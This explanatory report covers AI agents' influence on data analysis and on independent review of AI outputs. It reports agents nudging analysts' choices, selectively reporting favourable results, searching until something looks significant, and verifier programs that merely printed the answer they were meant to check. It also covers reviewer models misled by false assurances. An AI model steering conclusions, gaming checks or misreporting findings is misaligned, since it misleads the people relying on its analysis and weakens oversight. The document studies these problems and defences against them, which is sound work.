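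The analysts had some reason to take the agent's advice, since they knew the methods but were new to farming, and the agent gave honest arguments for options that experts could accept. Taking such advice may be a sensible way to save time when the choice makes little difference to the result. Here, however, the choices could move the estimate across the board's threshold, and most analysts would have accepted the opposite advice just as readily, so the board would think it was getting an expert's judgement when much of the answer depended on a coin toss.

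The trial probably overstates the influence of an ordinary agent, because the agent in it was instructed to argue for one side. It also used a single task with artificial data, and analysts working in their own field might hold firmer views. But the analysts in the trial neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of decisions, so many choices may have needed little persuasion.

Another limitation is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing their methods after seeing the results. The late registration matters little here because the effect, at 72 points, is far from borderline.

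### Faster work and fewer serious flaws

The agent also appeared to make the work quicker and better. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, gives median times of 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without it. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it.

This comparison was apparently not randomised. According to 新智元, the researchers recruited 61 analysts, and 11 of them chose to work without AI. The percentages therefore correspond to about three flawed analyses out of 50 with AI and six out of 11 without it. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the analysts who chose to work without AI may have differed in skill, motivation or familiarity with the tools. The coin tosses decided only which side the agent took, so they provide no evidence about the benefits of using it.

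*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and as a result finished less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have delegated more, which could explain the invalid solutions.

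The two results can both be true, because an agent may prevent many coding mistakes and still leave its user less able to notice those that remain. Neither result shows whether the user chose independently between two sound options.

### When every team uses the same model

The trial assigned the agent's preferences by coin toss, so different analysts received different advice. An ordinary agent's preferences come from its training and may be the same for everyone. To check this, the researchers repeatedly ran an agent with no assigned side on the same task. KIberblick reports that it chose the same five options in 91% of the runs. Five choices with two options each allow 32 combinations, so coin tosses would produce any particular one only about 3% of the time.

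Suppose ten teams use this agent and follow its preference on 86% of decisions, independently of one another. The chance that a team follows it on all four analytic choices is 0.86⁴, or about 55%, so five or six teams would make the same four choices. If the teams chose by coin toss instead, fewer than one on average would match a given set of choices. The estimate is probably too high, since an unmodified agent may argue less persistently, but the teams would still agree a lot even if they followed the agent much less often.

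Agreement between teams is strong confirmation when they work independently and reach the same answer by different routes, because they are unlikely to all depend on the same questionable assumption. Teams that received their assumptions from one model are closer to a single team whose work has been copied, but someone who saw these reports might still take their agreement as strong confirmation. In the tax office, ten teams might all use the change in the gap, count every pound equally, and recommend extending the scheme. Their agreement would not help establish whether the gap for large businesses would have closed without the advice.

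Running the same agent many times has the same weakness. It shows that the agent is consistent, but the agent can make the same doubtful assumption every time. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes would also miss the problem, because each report could be sound.

### Twenty runs on an immigration question

Alizadeh and colleagues found much more variety when they gave the immigration question from the 73-team project to two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent completed 20 runs with no memory of earlier ones. In each run, it planned the study, wrote and ran the code, and stated a conclusion. The researchers compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

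| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of estimates per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Estimates that could not be distinguished from zero | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Typical overlap in methods between two models from the group | About 0.45 | About 0.45 | 0.70 |

The last row covers 174 possible features of a statistical model, such as which countries it includes. An overlap of 0.45 means two models shared 45% of the features that appeared in at least one of them. Claude Code's models were as varied as the human teams' by this measure, while Codex's were more alike. The agents' estimates were similar to the human teams' for most outcomes.

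This seems to conflict with the 91% agreement in Anthropic's test of an unmodified agent because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic's figure covers five major choices with two options each, while the immigration study counted 174 mostly smaller choices. An agent can vary many details from run to run while making the same few major choices. Each immigration run also produced many estimates, partly to test whether the result held when the method changed, and these all added to the measured variety. A board that asks for one recommendation may see only the main analysis.

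The immigration study also found that the agents made some choices repeatedly. In its main analysis, Claude Code typically included two measures of immigration in the same model, the "stock" (immigrants' share of the population) and the "flow" of recent arrivals. None of the 342 models from the sampled human teams combined them. Both agents also tended to study a narrow group of countries. Only 5% of Codex runs and 10% of Claude Code runs included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of human teams.

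The findings are therefore compatible, but the tasks and model versions also differed, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the method of counting. An organisation that wants to know how uniform its own agent is should count the choices that change the estimate, because runs can differ in many details and still all make the same assumption about the comparison group.

### Giving the agent a belief

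Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the 20 runs with a prompt describing the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. Both agents altered some methods, but their average estimates barely changed. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in five runs, up from two, and Codex in four, up from three. These increases are small enough to be due to chance.

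The effect was different when the researchers explicitly asked the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The number of Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to 18, even though its full set of estimates changed little. For Codex, the number rose only from three to five.

Claude Code seldom reached its new verdicts by relaxing a stated rule. More often, its plan had no rule for reaching a verdict, such as "at least four of the six main estimates must be negative and significant". Of the 12 plans without such a rule under the new prompt, at least ten led to a verdict of support, compared with two of nine under the ordinary prompt. A comparison of the estimates would not have revealed this change, even though someone who read only the conclusions would have thought that the evidence had changed.

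A second study of the same immigration question found that a belief alone could change the result an agent reported. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave some agents a pro-immigration belief and others an anti-immigration one, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, about 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers with opposing views.

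The groups were almost identical in the first round and diverged as agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. Choosing a final report widened the gap further. Agents with the pro-immigration belief more often used the flow measure, which tended to give positive results, while stock measures tended to give negative ones. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes.

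The two studies' results probably differ because they measured different stages of the analysis. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in each run, which would hide selective reporting, whereas Miao and colleagues compared the one result that each agent selected. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs and gave their agents ten rounds to respond to what they found. The studies used different model versions too, so this explanation remains untested.

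Across four research questions, 86% of the agents' reports passed another AI's check for major errors, but the gap remained among those that passed. Most of the expert reviewers accepted 31 of a sample of 40 reports.

An agent's own beliefs can affect its analysis, even when the user doesn't supply any. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) first measured agents' existing beliefs, then gave the agents identical numbers presented as evidence on different subjects. In all three areas tested, agents most often reached a positive conclusion when it matched what they already believed. This may be reasonable, since a strong prior belief should affect how someone weighs ambiguous data, but a reader who treats the agent's report as new evidence would count that belief twice.

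### Searching until something looks significant

An agent can also choose its analysis because the result looks good. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, created data from an imaginary employment programme that had no effect. A test fixed in advance would give a "significant" result in about 5% of such datasets. When they asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%.

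This can happen even when every calculation is correct. The data contained nine outcomes, each measured at two dates, which allowed 18 tests. If those tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in about 60% of datasets. Agents could also choose subgroups and control variables, which created more chances of a significant result.

The researchers' remedy takes advantage of the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. They rerun it on random parts of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If it does so more often where that analysis looks favourable, they raise the reported p-value:

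corrected p = p × (rate of choosing the analysis when it looks favourable / overall rate of choosing it)

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.02. In the reruns, it chooses the same analysis 60% of the time when the result is at least that favourable and 20% of the time otherwise. Overall, it chooses that analysis 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 20%, or 20.8%, of the time. The corrected p is 0.02 × 60/20.8, or about 0.058, which no longer meets the usual 0.05 standard. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

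Miao and colleagues propose a different check, which keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. They use agents with different beliefs to generate thousands of defensible analyses, then calculate how extreme a reported result is among them. This cost about $100 for the immigration question. The central 95% of analyses ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one, a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average margin of error within a single analysis. The results depend on the models and prompts used, so the range would be too narrow if all the agents shared an assumption.

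Neither check fully covers how the analysts worked in Anthropic's trial. The correction by Gunsilius and colleagues assumes the instructions stay fixed and do not depend on the data. An analyst who reads an early result, discusses it with the agent and then asks for a different comparison has added a human choice that nobody can rerun.

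## Independent review

Ten teams that take their assumptions from one agent provide little more evidence than a single team, and any second check can have the same problem. A review is independent if its errors are neither caused by the output under review nor shared with it. Putting reviewers in separate departments is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, since colleagues who sit together may miss different errors, and reviewers in separate departments may miss the same ones because both saw the model's score.

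### How often two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share p of the errors they are given, and that their misses have a correlation r. If r is 0, a miss by one reviewer makes a miss by the other no more likely. If r is 1, they always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

p² + r · p(1 − p).

With p = 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation (r) | Errors that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
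|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

Showing the second reviewer the first answer raises r, the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. If the second reviewer copies the first answer in a share c of cases and judges the rest alone, both reviewers miss c · p + (1 − c) · p² of the errors, where p is the miss rate of each reviewer working alone. This equals p² + c · p(1 − p), so r equals c. If the second reviewer copies half the time and works carefully the other half, r is 0.5.

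Sharing data raises r even if the reviewers never communicate. Suppose one in ten of the tax office's errors depends on a forged invoice that looks genuine. Each reviewer misses 82% of those errors and 2% of the others, so each still misses 10% overall. But 6.8% of all errors now get past both reviewers, so r is 0.64. A third reader of the same file would add little, whereas a request to the supplier's bank could expose the forgery. If the second reviewer is another copy of the same model, r may be close to 1, since a model tends to make the same choices each time it runs.

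Differences between people and software can make r lower. In Knowable Magazine, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz describes an imaginary tool that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%, and he expects a radiologist to find some of the 5% that the tool misses. If the misses were independent, both would miss only 0.5% of nodules. If the radiologist missed every nodule that the tool missed, the figure would be 5%, and the radiologist would add nothing. The two accuracy figures alone can't show which case applies.

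### Blind double reading in breast screening

Breast screening provides the largest body of evidence on second reviews. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* explains that one person reads each mammogram in most of the United States, while two people read it in many other countries. If the two readers disagree, one or more colleagues decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, which is called arbitration. In blind reading, the second reader cannot see the first reader's decision.

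*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second reading in records of 1.12 million women at 43 English centres. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, a second reader who could see that decision agreed 74.7% of the time, and a blinded one 69.8%. Seeing the decision therefore removed about one in six disagreements and the arbitration they would have led to. When the first reader did not recall the woman, blinding made no difference.

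The effect on patients is less clear. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women with blind reading and 4.16% without it, and found cancer in 0.88% and 0.86% respectively. The difference in cancers could easily be due to chance. The centres also chose their own methods. First readers, who had no earlier decision to see under either method, recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader was blinded, so other differences between centres explain part of the result.

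Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of a programme without arbitration. Blind double reading detected 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for unblinded double reading, but it also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The evidence that seeing the first reader's answer influences the second reader is therefore stronger than the evidence that blinding increases cancer detection.

### AI as one of the readers

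In 2021 and 2022, the ScreenTrustCAD trial at a Stockholm hospital added an AI system as a blind third reader of mammograms from 55,581 women. If either radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it with all the AI's markings in view. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) worked out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

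| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

The AI found 19 cancers that neither radiologist flagged, and the radiologists found 23 that the AI did not. This is why one radiologist with the AI did at least as well as two radiologists, although the AI alone found slightly fewer cancers than the pair. The trial took place at one hospital with experienced radiologists, and the AI's manufacturer paid part of the cost.

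The trial could count only the cancers that at least one reader flagged. By these figures, about two cancers would have escaped all three readers if the AI's misses had been independent of the radiologists'. The true number was probably much higher. In another Swedish trial, 1.76 per 1,000 women screened with ordinary double reading developed an interval cancer, which is diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. That rate would give about 98 cases among the Stockholm women. Some of those tumours would have grown after the screening, but others would have been present and hard for any reader to see.

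When an independent reader disagrees with the first reader, someone has to arbitrate. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested arbitration in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using old mammograms from 45,602 women in London. They replaced the original second reader with an AI system and asked pairs of specialists to settle the disagreements.

| Share of cancers flagged | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
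|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers, after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening, before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Cancers found at the next screening, after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The AI more than doubled the number of early warnings, partly because it flagged more women overall, but arbitration then removed most of the gain. The specialists overruled 93 correct AI recalls, but also 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, so their scepticism was usually right. Some of the 93 decisions were understandable, because the AI had marked only the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases in which Warren and colleagues knew the tumour's location.

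The Stockholm radiologists were sceptical of the AI too. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Among the women they recalled, 22% of the AI group had cancer, compared with 3.4% of the other group. Every 1,000 AI flags therefore led to 46 recalls and about ten detected cancers, while every 1,000 flags from a single radiologist led to 142 recalls and about five detected cancers. The radiologists' discussions probably dismissed some correct AI flags, although only later follow-up could show how many.

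This looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency when four radiologists could see the first reader's markings. When first readings were equally correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from an AI, mainly because radiologists removed its false alarms. Telling them whether the first reader was a person or an AI raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%), because the AI's first readings contained more false alarms. Almost 40% of the 220 women had cancer, so the radiologists were working in unusual conditions.

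AI can also improve screening without acting as an independent reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the Swedish MASAI trial, in which about 106,000 women were randomly assigned to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas. AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, with no increase in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

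MASAI tested a whole system, so it can't show whether the radiologists would have done better or worse without seeing the AI's markings. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates a combined result for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean trial, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions.

### Judging before seeing the output

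Blind double reading needs two readers for every case. An alternative needs only one, who records a judgement before seeing the system's output and can then revise it. The best-known evidence for this method is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people recruited online were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the photographs.

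Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. They had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| Share who identified the right ingredient | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
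| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled people's accuracy, but they still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the photographs where the AI was right, so people also seem to have rejected more good advice. Participants tended to give lower ratings to the designs with which they caught more of the AI's errors, which could make such designs hard to keep in daily use.

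The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore supports making people pause or take an extra step, but it doesn't show that judging first is better than waiting.

### The heart-sound trial

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised trial with a less encouraging result, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI to help them classify heart sounds, then reduced its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw.

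The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had become worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly. One group had to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

The trial is strong evidence against relying on individual reviewers to notice that a system has failed. These physicians had access to contrary evidence, and the failure was far more abrupt than most real ones, yet most did not report it. The trial also shows that judging first does not protect people in every setting.

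Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so a physician who always accepted them would have scored zero. The physicians' accuracy was 58%, which means they rejected the AI's answer in at least 58% of cases. This result does not show that they followed the AI blindly. They often overruled individual answers without concluding that the whole system was broken.

The trial also does not show that judging first is generally harmful. If each group had about 24 physicians, the 13-point gap equals about three people's scores, and Neely gives no margin of error for it. The task tested a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The researchers call the result initial evidence.

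The AI's being wrong every time may also have put physicians who judged first at a disadvantage. If there were only two possible answers, it would have agreed with every mistaken first judgement and contradicted every correct one. An AI that is wrong one time in ten would usually do the opposite. This explanation is untested, but it shows why a result at 0% reliability may not apply to a system that mostly works.

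The trial also tested only whether judging first improves the physician's final answer. An organisation that records first judgements could use them to detect a change in the AI's reliability, even if none of its physicians noticed anything wrong, because these judgements do not depend on the AI's output. Suppose that physicians working alone choose correctly between two answers 80% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Their first judgements would disagree with the AI in 26% of cases when the AI is 90% reliable, 44% at 60%, 50% at 50% and 80% at 0%.

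Final decisions are weaker evidence because the AI has already influenced them, but they can still show that a reviewer agrees with it too often. Nina Kottler, a radiologist interviewed by Knowable Magazine, suggests speaking to any colleague who accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate. On average, that colleague will have accepted at least four wrong results.

### Releasing case information in stages

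Forensic laboratories can protect a first judgement by controlling when an examiner receives each piece of information, a procedure known as linear sequential unmasking. For a fingerprint, it works roughly as follows:

1. The examiner marks the features of the crime-scene print and records how clear they are.
2. A colleague then releases the suspect's print for comparison.
3. The examiner records a conclusion before learning about a confession, a database score or another examiner's opinion.
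4. If the examiner later changes the first set of notes, the file keeps both versions and the reason for the change.

The order matters because an unclear mark can look like a matching feature once the examiner knows what to look for. If the examiner in the Robert Williams case had recorded the features visible in the image of the thief before making her comparison, a defence lawyer could have checked whether the comparison relied on any others.

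Staged release cannot make the comparison independent of the search, because the examiner would still be judging the resemblance that caused the software to select Williams.

Hiding the score may not be enough in the tax office either. If reviewers receive only returns that the model has flagged, they know each return was flagged even without seeing its score. The office would have to mix in unflagged returns, which would also provide the random audits it needs to estimate missed fraud.

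### Planting known errors

The tax office could measure how much its reviewers defer to the system by mixing files with known answers into their work. Neely recommends such a test to any organisation that relies on human oversight, and also recommends setting thresholds at which the system must hand a decision over to a person.

The test needs a reasonable number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Giving the same errors to two reviewers who can't see each other's answers also makes it possible to measure the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20 of 200 errors and their misses are independent, they should have about two misses in common. Eleven shared misses would mean a correlation of 0.5, and the second reviewer would catch only nine of the 20 errors the first one missed.

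Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. If 1% of a model's outputs are wrong and the manager raises this to 6%, reviewers may become more alert because they encounter errors more often. Planted errors may also be cruder than real ones. A manager who changes a few totals at random will learn whether reviewers check totals, but not whether they would notice that the model treats careless bookkeeping as fraud. The best errors to plant are real ones that earlier investigations uncovered, without the clues that exposed them. The office must also keep a secure list of the planted files so that no taxpayer is penalized because of a test.

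### A second AI as the reviewer

A second AI can review every output without getting tired, and ScreenTrustCAD shows that an AI can find errors that people miss. But it is hard to make the second AI independent of the first. The two may have learned from much of the same data, and the second often receives the first's conclusions along with the case.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied what happens when those conclusions are wrong. They asked language models to find security flaws in code and gave them notes from an automatic code-checking tool. Some notes contained a false assurance, such as a claim that the code checked a number before using it. Others contained a false alarm, claiming that a safety check was missing. Reading the code was enough to disprove either kind.

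False assurances lowered the share of real flaws that DeepSeek's deepseek-chat detected to 64%, from 75% when it was given true notes about the same operations. The largest drop in any model was 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on sound code from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model then looked for the safety check and found it. Its answers disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

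The size of the effect varied between models, and one that flagged nearly everything was hardly affected by either kind of note. But the general pattern resembles an omission error, because a model tends to check less when a note says everything is in order than when it says something is missing. The English screening readers showed the opposite pattern, deferring to a colleague's suspicion but not to reassurance, so findings about human reviewers can't be assumed to apply to models.

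Liu and Gao also had deepseek-chat give a verdict before it saw the notes and then reconsider. This made true notes more useful, but when the notes gave false assurances, it raised accuracy by only about five percentage points in a development test, which they did not repeat on new code. As with people, a first judgement offers limited protection if the reviewer can later abandon it.

An organisation that uses a second AI should therefore give it the original documents but withhold the first system's answer and any statement about what that system has already checked. Otherwise, the second AI may simply repeat the answer. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, some verifier programs merely printed the answer they were supposed to check. The organisation should also record the second AI's verdict separately.

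Even a second AI that hasn't seen the first one's answers may share its errors, so the organisation has to measure the correlation between their errors, r, on cases with known answers. Suppose that two models each miss 50 of 500 known errors. If five of the misses coincide, r is 0 and the second model catches 45 of the first model's 50 misses. If 40 coincide, r is 0.78 and it catches only ten. Using models from different companies may lower r, but doesn't guarantee it.

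### Reviewing everything or a sample

A second review of every item can be worthwhile when each missed error is serious. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screenings in which the first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second reader added 82 diagnoses, but this required 99,013 more readings and led to 612 more recalls, 530 of them for women without cancer. That is about 1,200 readings for each additional cancer. A second reading of a random 5% of the mammograms would have found only about four of the 82 cancers.

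The tax office can limit a second review to the 3,500 flags its reviewers upheld, where it could prevent harm. Those flags include 500 of the model's 2,000 false positives, a miss rate of 25%. Rereading the files would take 1,750 hours. If the second reviewers had the same miss rate and their errors were uncorrelated with the first reviewers' (r = 0), they would catch 375 of the 500 errors, at about 4.7 hours each. If r were 0.5, they would catch about 188, at 9.3 hours each. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewers takes almost no effort and could greatly increase the number of errors they catch in the same time.

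Sampling is better suited to monitoring a system than to correcting individual errors. According to The Regulatory Review, Price proposes spot checks of medical AI to establish over time that a system runs as intended. A random 10% of the upheld files would contain about 50 of the 500 errors, so most errors would remain. Correlated reviewers would also make the estimated error rate too low. With an r of 0.5, the second reviewers would notice about 19 of the 50 errors and report a rate of 5%, when the true rate is 14%.

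The office could instead use the same 1,750 hours to investigate 350 of the upheld files for five hours each, with bank records and calls to suppliers. This would correct fewer errors immediately than reading all 3,500 again, but it would show much more accurately how many errors there are and what causes them. If most of the errors involved restaurants, the office could correct the labels and reopen every restaurant case. If the errors had no common cause, it would have to find them one at a time, and a full second review would be more useful.

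MASAI took a middle course by using the AI's assessment to determine which mammograms got a second reader. This reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Warren and colleagues estimated savings of 36% and 44% in reading time from replacing the second reader with an AI at their two centres, even though arbitrations more than doubled at one and rose by 22% at the other. Both approaches leave some cases with only one human reader, so a programme that adopts either still needs to give a random sample of those cases a blind second reading.

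## Structured challenge

A challenger starts from a conclusion and is assigned to attack it, whereas an independent reviewer works from the original documents, ideally without knowing what anyone else concluded. If a tax reviewer decides that a restaurant owner hid cash sales, an independent reviewer would read the whole file afresh, while a challenger would ask what else could explain the low takings and which document could clear the owner.

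A challenge can be quicker than a second review because it focuses on the weak points of one argument. But the challenger knows the conclusion, which can still cause the anchoring that blind reading prevents. A challenger also needs a conclusion to attack. The tax office's reviewers reach a conclusion on each of the 5,000 flagged returns, but nobody argues for leaving the other 995,000 alone. Challenge is therefore better at catching commission errors than omission errors.

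### Devil's advocates and red teams

The best-known challenger is the devil's advocate, a post Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century for someone to argue against candidates for sainthood. The CIA's *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes how US intelligence agencies tried to set up a similar role after the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, so that their reports would properly express dissenting views.

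According to *Devil's Advocacy*, a short guide to the method, the advocate sets out the main judgement, its key assumptions and the evidence for it, then builds the best possible case for another explanation. The guide recommends this when nearly everyone agrees, when a group has worked on a question for a long time, or when a mistake would be too damaging. It also recommends the method to managers who want to reaffirm their group's confidence, which is a doubtful reason because the method can raise confidence without improving the judgement. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, cite academic studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes made people surer of the view they already preferred.

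In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether a challenger's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Participants thought they were exchanging arguments with other people, but the researchers had written the arguments in advance. Two of these fictitious people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. A third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high award. When B argued for a high award, the researchers told some participants that B sincerely held this view and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

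When participants then listed their thoughts, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly listed further support for their original view. In a second experiment, Nemeth and colleagues counted and rated the solutions that people proposed, and sincere dissent again worked better than devil's advocacy. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that someone who really disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can have a real argument with a person who is pretending.

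These experiments measured how people thought, not whether they reached the right answer, so they don't show that sincere dissent makes decisions more accurate. They do suggest choosing a challenger who already has doubts. If two tax reviewers record their judgements separately and disagree about a flag, the office could ask the one who thinks the taxpayer is honest to argue against the flag.

A red team is a group that takes on the role. The UK Resilience Academy's *Red Teaming Handbook* page defines red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques to help someone make a better-informed decision. This usually means testing an organisation's plans and assumptions. In a related method, which *A Tradecraft Primer* calls "Team B", two teams analyse the same problem from opposing assumptions.

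The British military's guidance has moved away from separate teams. The third edition of the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2024) encourages a "red team mindset" that anyone can adopt. This is cheaper and can be applied to more decisions, but the challenge is less independent, because staff who challenge their own team's work have usually read the same reports as their colleagues and made the same assumptions.

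### The cost of challenging correct conclusions

An assigned challenger argues against both right and wrong conclusions, and may persuade reviewers to reject more of each. The reviewer in the earlier example rejected 45% of a model's wrong verdicts and 5% of its right ones. A challenger might, for example, raise those shares to 60% and 10%.

| Model's accuracy | After review | After review with a challenger |
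|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 78% |
| 80% | 85% | 84% |
| 95% | 92.5% | 88.5% |

The tax office's flags are right 60% of the time, so this challenger would improve decisions about them. With a more accurate model, the same challenger would catch more errors but lower overall accuracy. A better challenger would persuade people mainly when the model is wrong, which depends on the evidence rather than on how hard the challenger argues.

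### A matrix for one restaurant

Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, tries to make the evidence do this work. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias in intelligence analysis. The full procedure has eight steps, but its core is:

1. List all the reasonable explanations, or hypotheses.
2. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence.
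3. Mark whether each piece of evidence fits or conflicts with each hypothesis.
4. Cross out evidence that does not help to separate the hypotheses.
5. Choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, instead of the one with the most in its favour.
6. Check whether the choice depends on one doubtful item, and note what new evidence would change it.

Suppose that the model gives a restaurant's return a score of 0.93 because its declared sales fell sharply. The reviewer considers three explanations.

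| Evidence | The owner hid cash sales | The owner kept careless records | The restaurant had fewer customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's score is 0.93 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Some receipts are missing | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Food purchases did not fall | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Some sales appear twice in the accounts | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |

The first two rows can be discarded because they don't help to choose between the explanations, although they are the items most likely to have persuaded the reviewer. The model scores returns by their resemblance to old cases, so a sharp fall in sales affects the score in the same way whatever its cause. A reviewer who expects fraud might see missing receipts as concealment, but careless owners and honest owners having a bad year lose receipts too. Both items are like the sets of numbers that Wason's students tried, which fitted both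 the students' own rule and the true one.

The other two rows do separate the explanations. A restaurant with fewer customers should buy less food, and an owner who wants to hide income has little reason to record sales twice. No evidence counts against careless bookkeeping, so ACH favours it.

That choice depends on the double entries. If a faulty till caused them, the evidence would support hidden sales and carelessness equally, and the reviewer would need new evidence. The card company's own record of payments could provide it. A careless owner would probably leave out some card sales as well as cash sales, while an owner hiding income would have more reason to leave out only cash.

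The matrix also has a serious gap, because it has no place for how common each explanation is. Suppose that among flagged restaurants like this one, twice as many owners hid sales as kept careless records. Suppose too that double entries appear in 30% of the first group's accounts and 50% of the second's. The odds of hidden sales against carelessness are then

2 × (0.3 / 0.5) = 1.2.

Hidden sales remain slightly more likely than carelessness, although the matrix favors carelessness. The word "conflicts" made a modest difference, 30% versus 50%, look like a reason to reject one explanation.

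### Trials of competing hypotheses

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They gave a randomly chosen half a half-day of training in ACH and told them to use it, and let the other half work however they liked.

All the analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as the language spoken, were in each. From these figures the researchers could calculate the right answer, which was that the man most probably came from the Conda tribe, with a 46% chance, although the Dengo tribe was the largest.

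| | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well evidence separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
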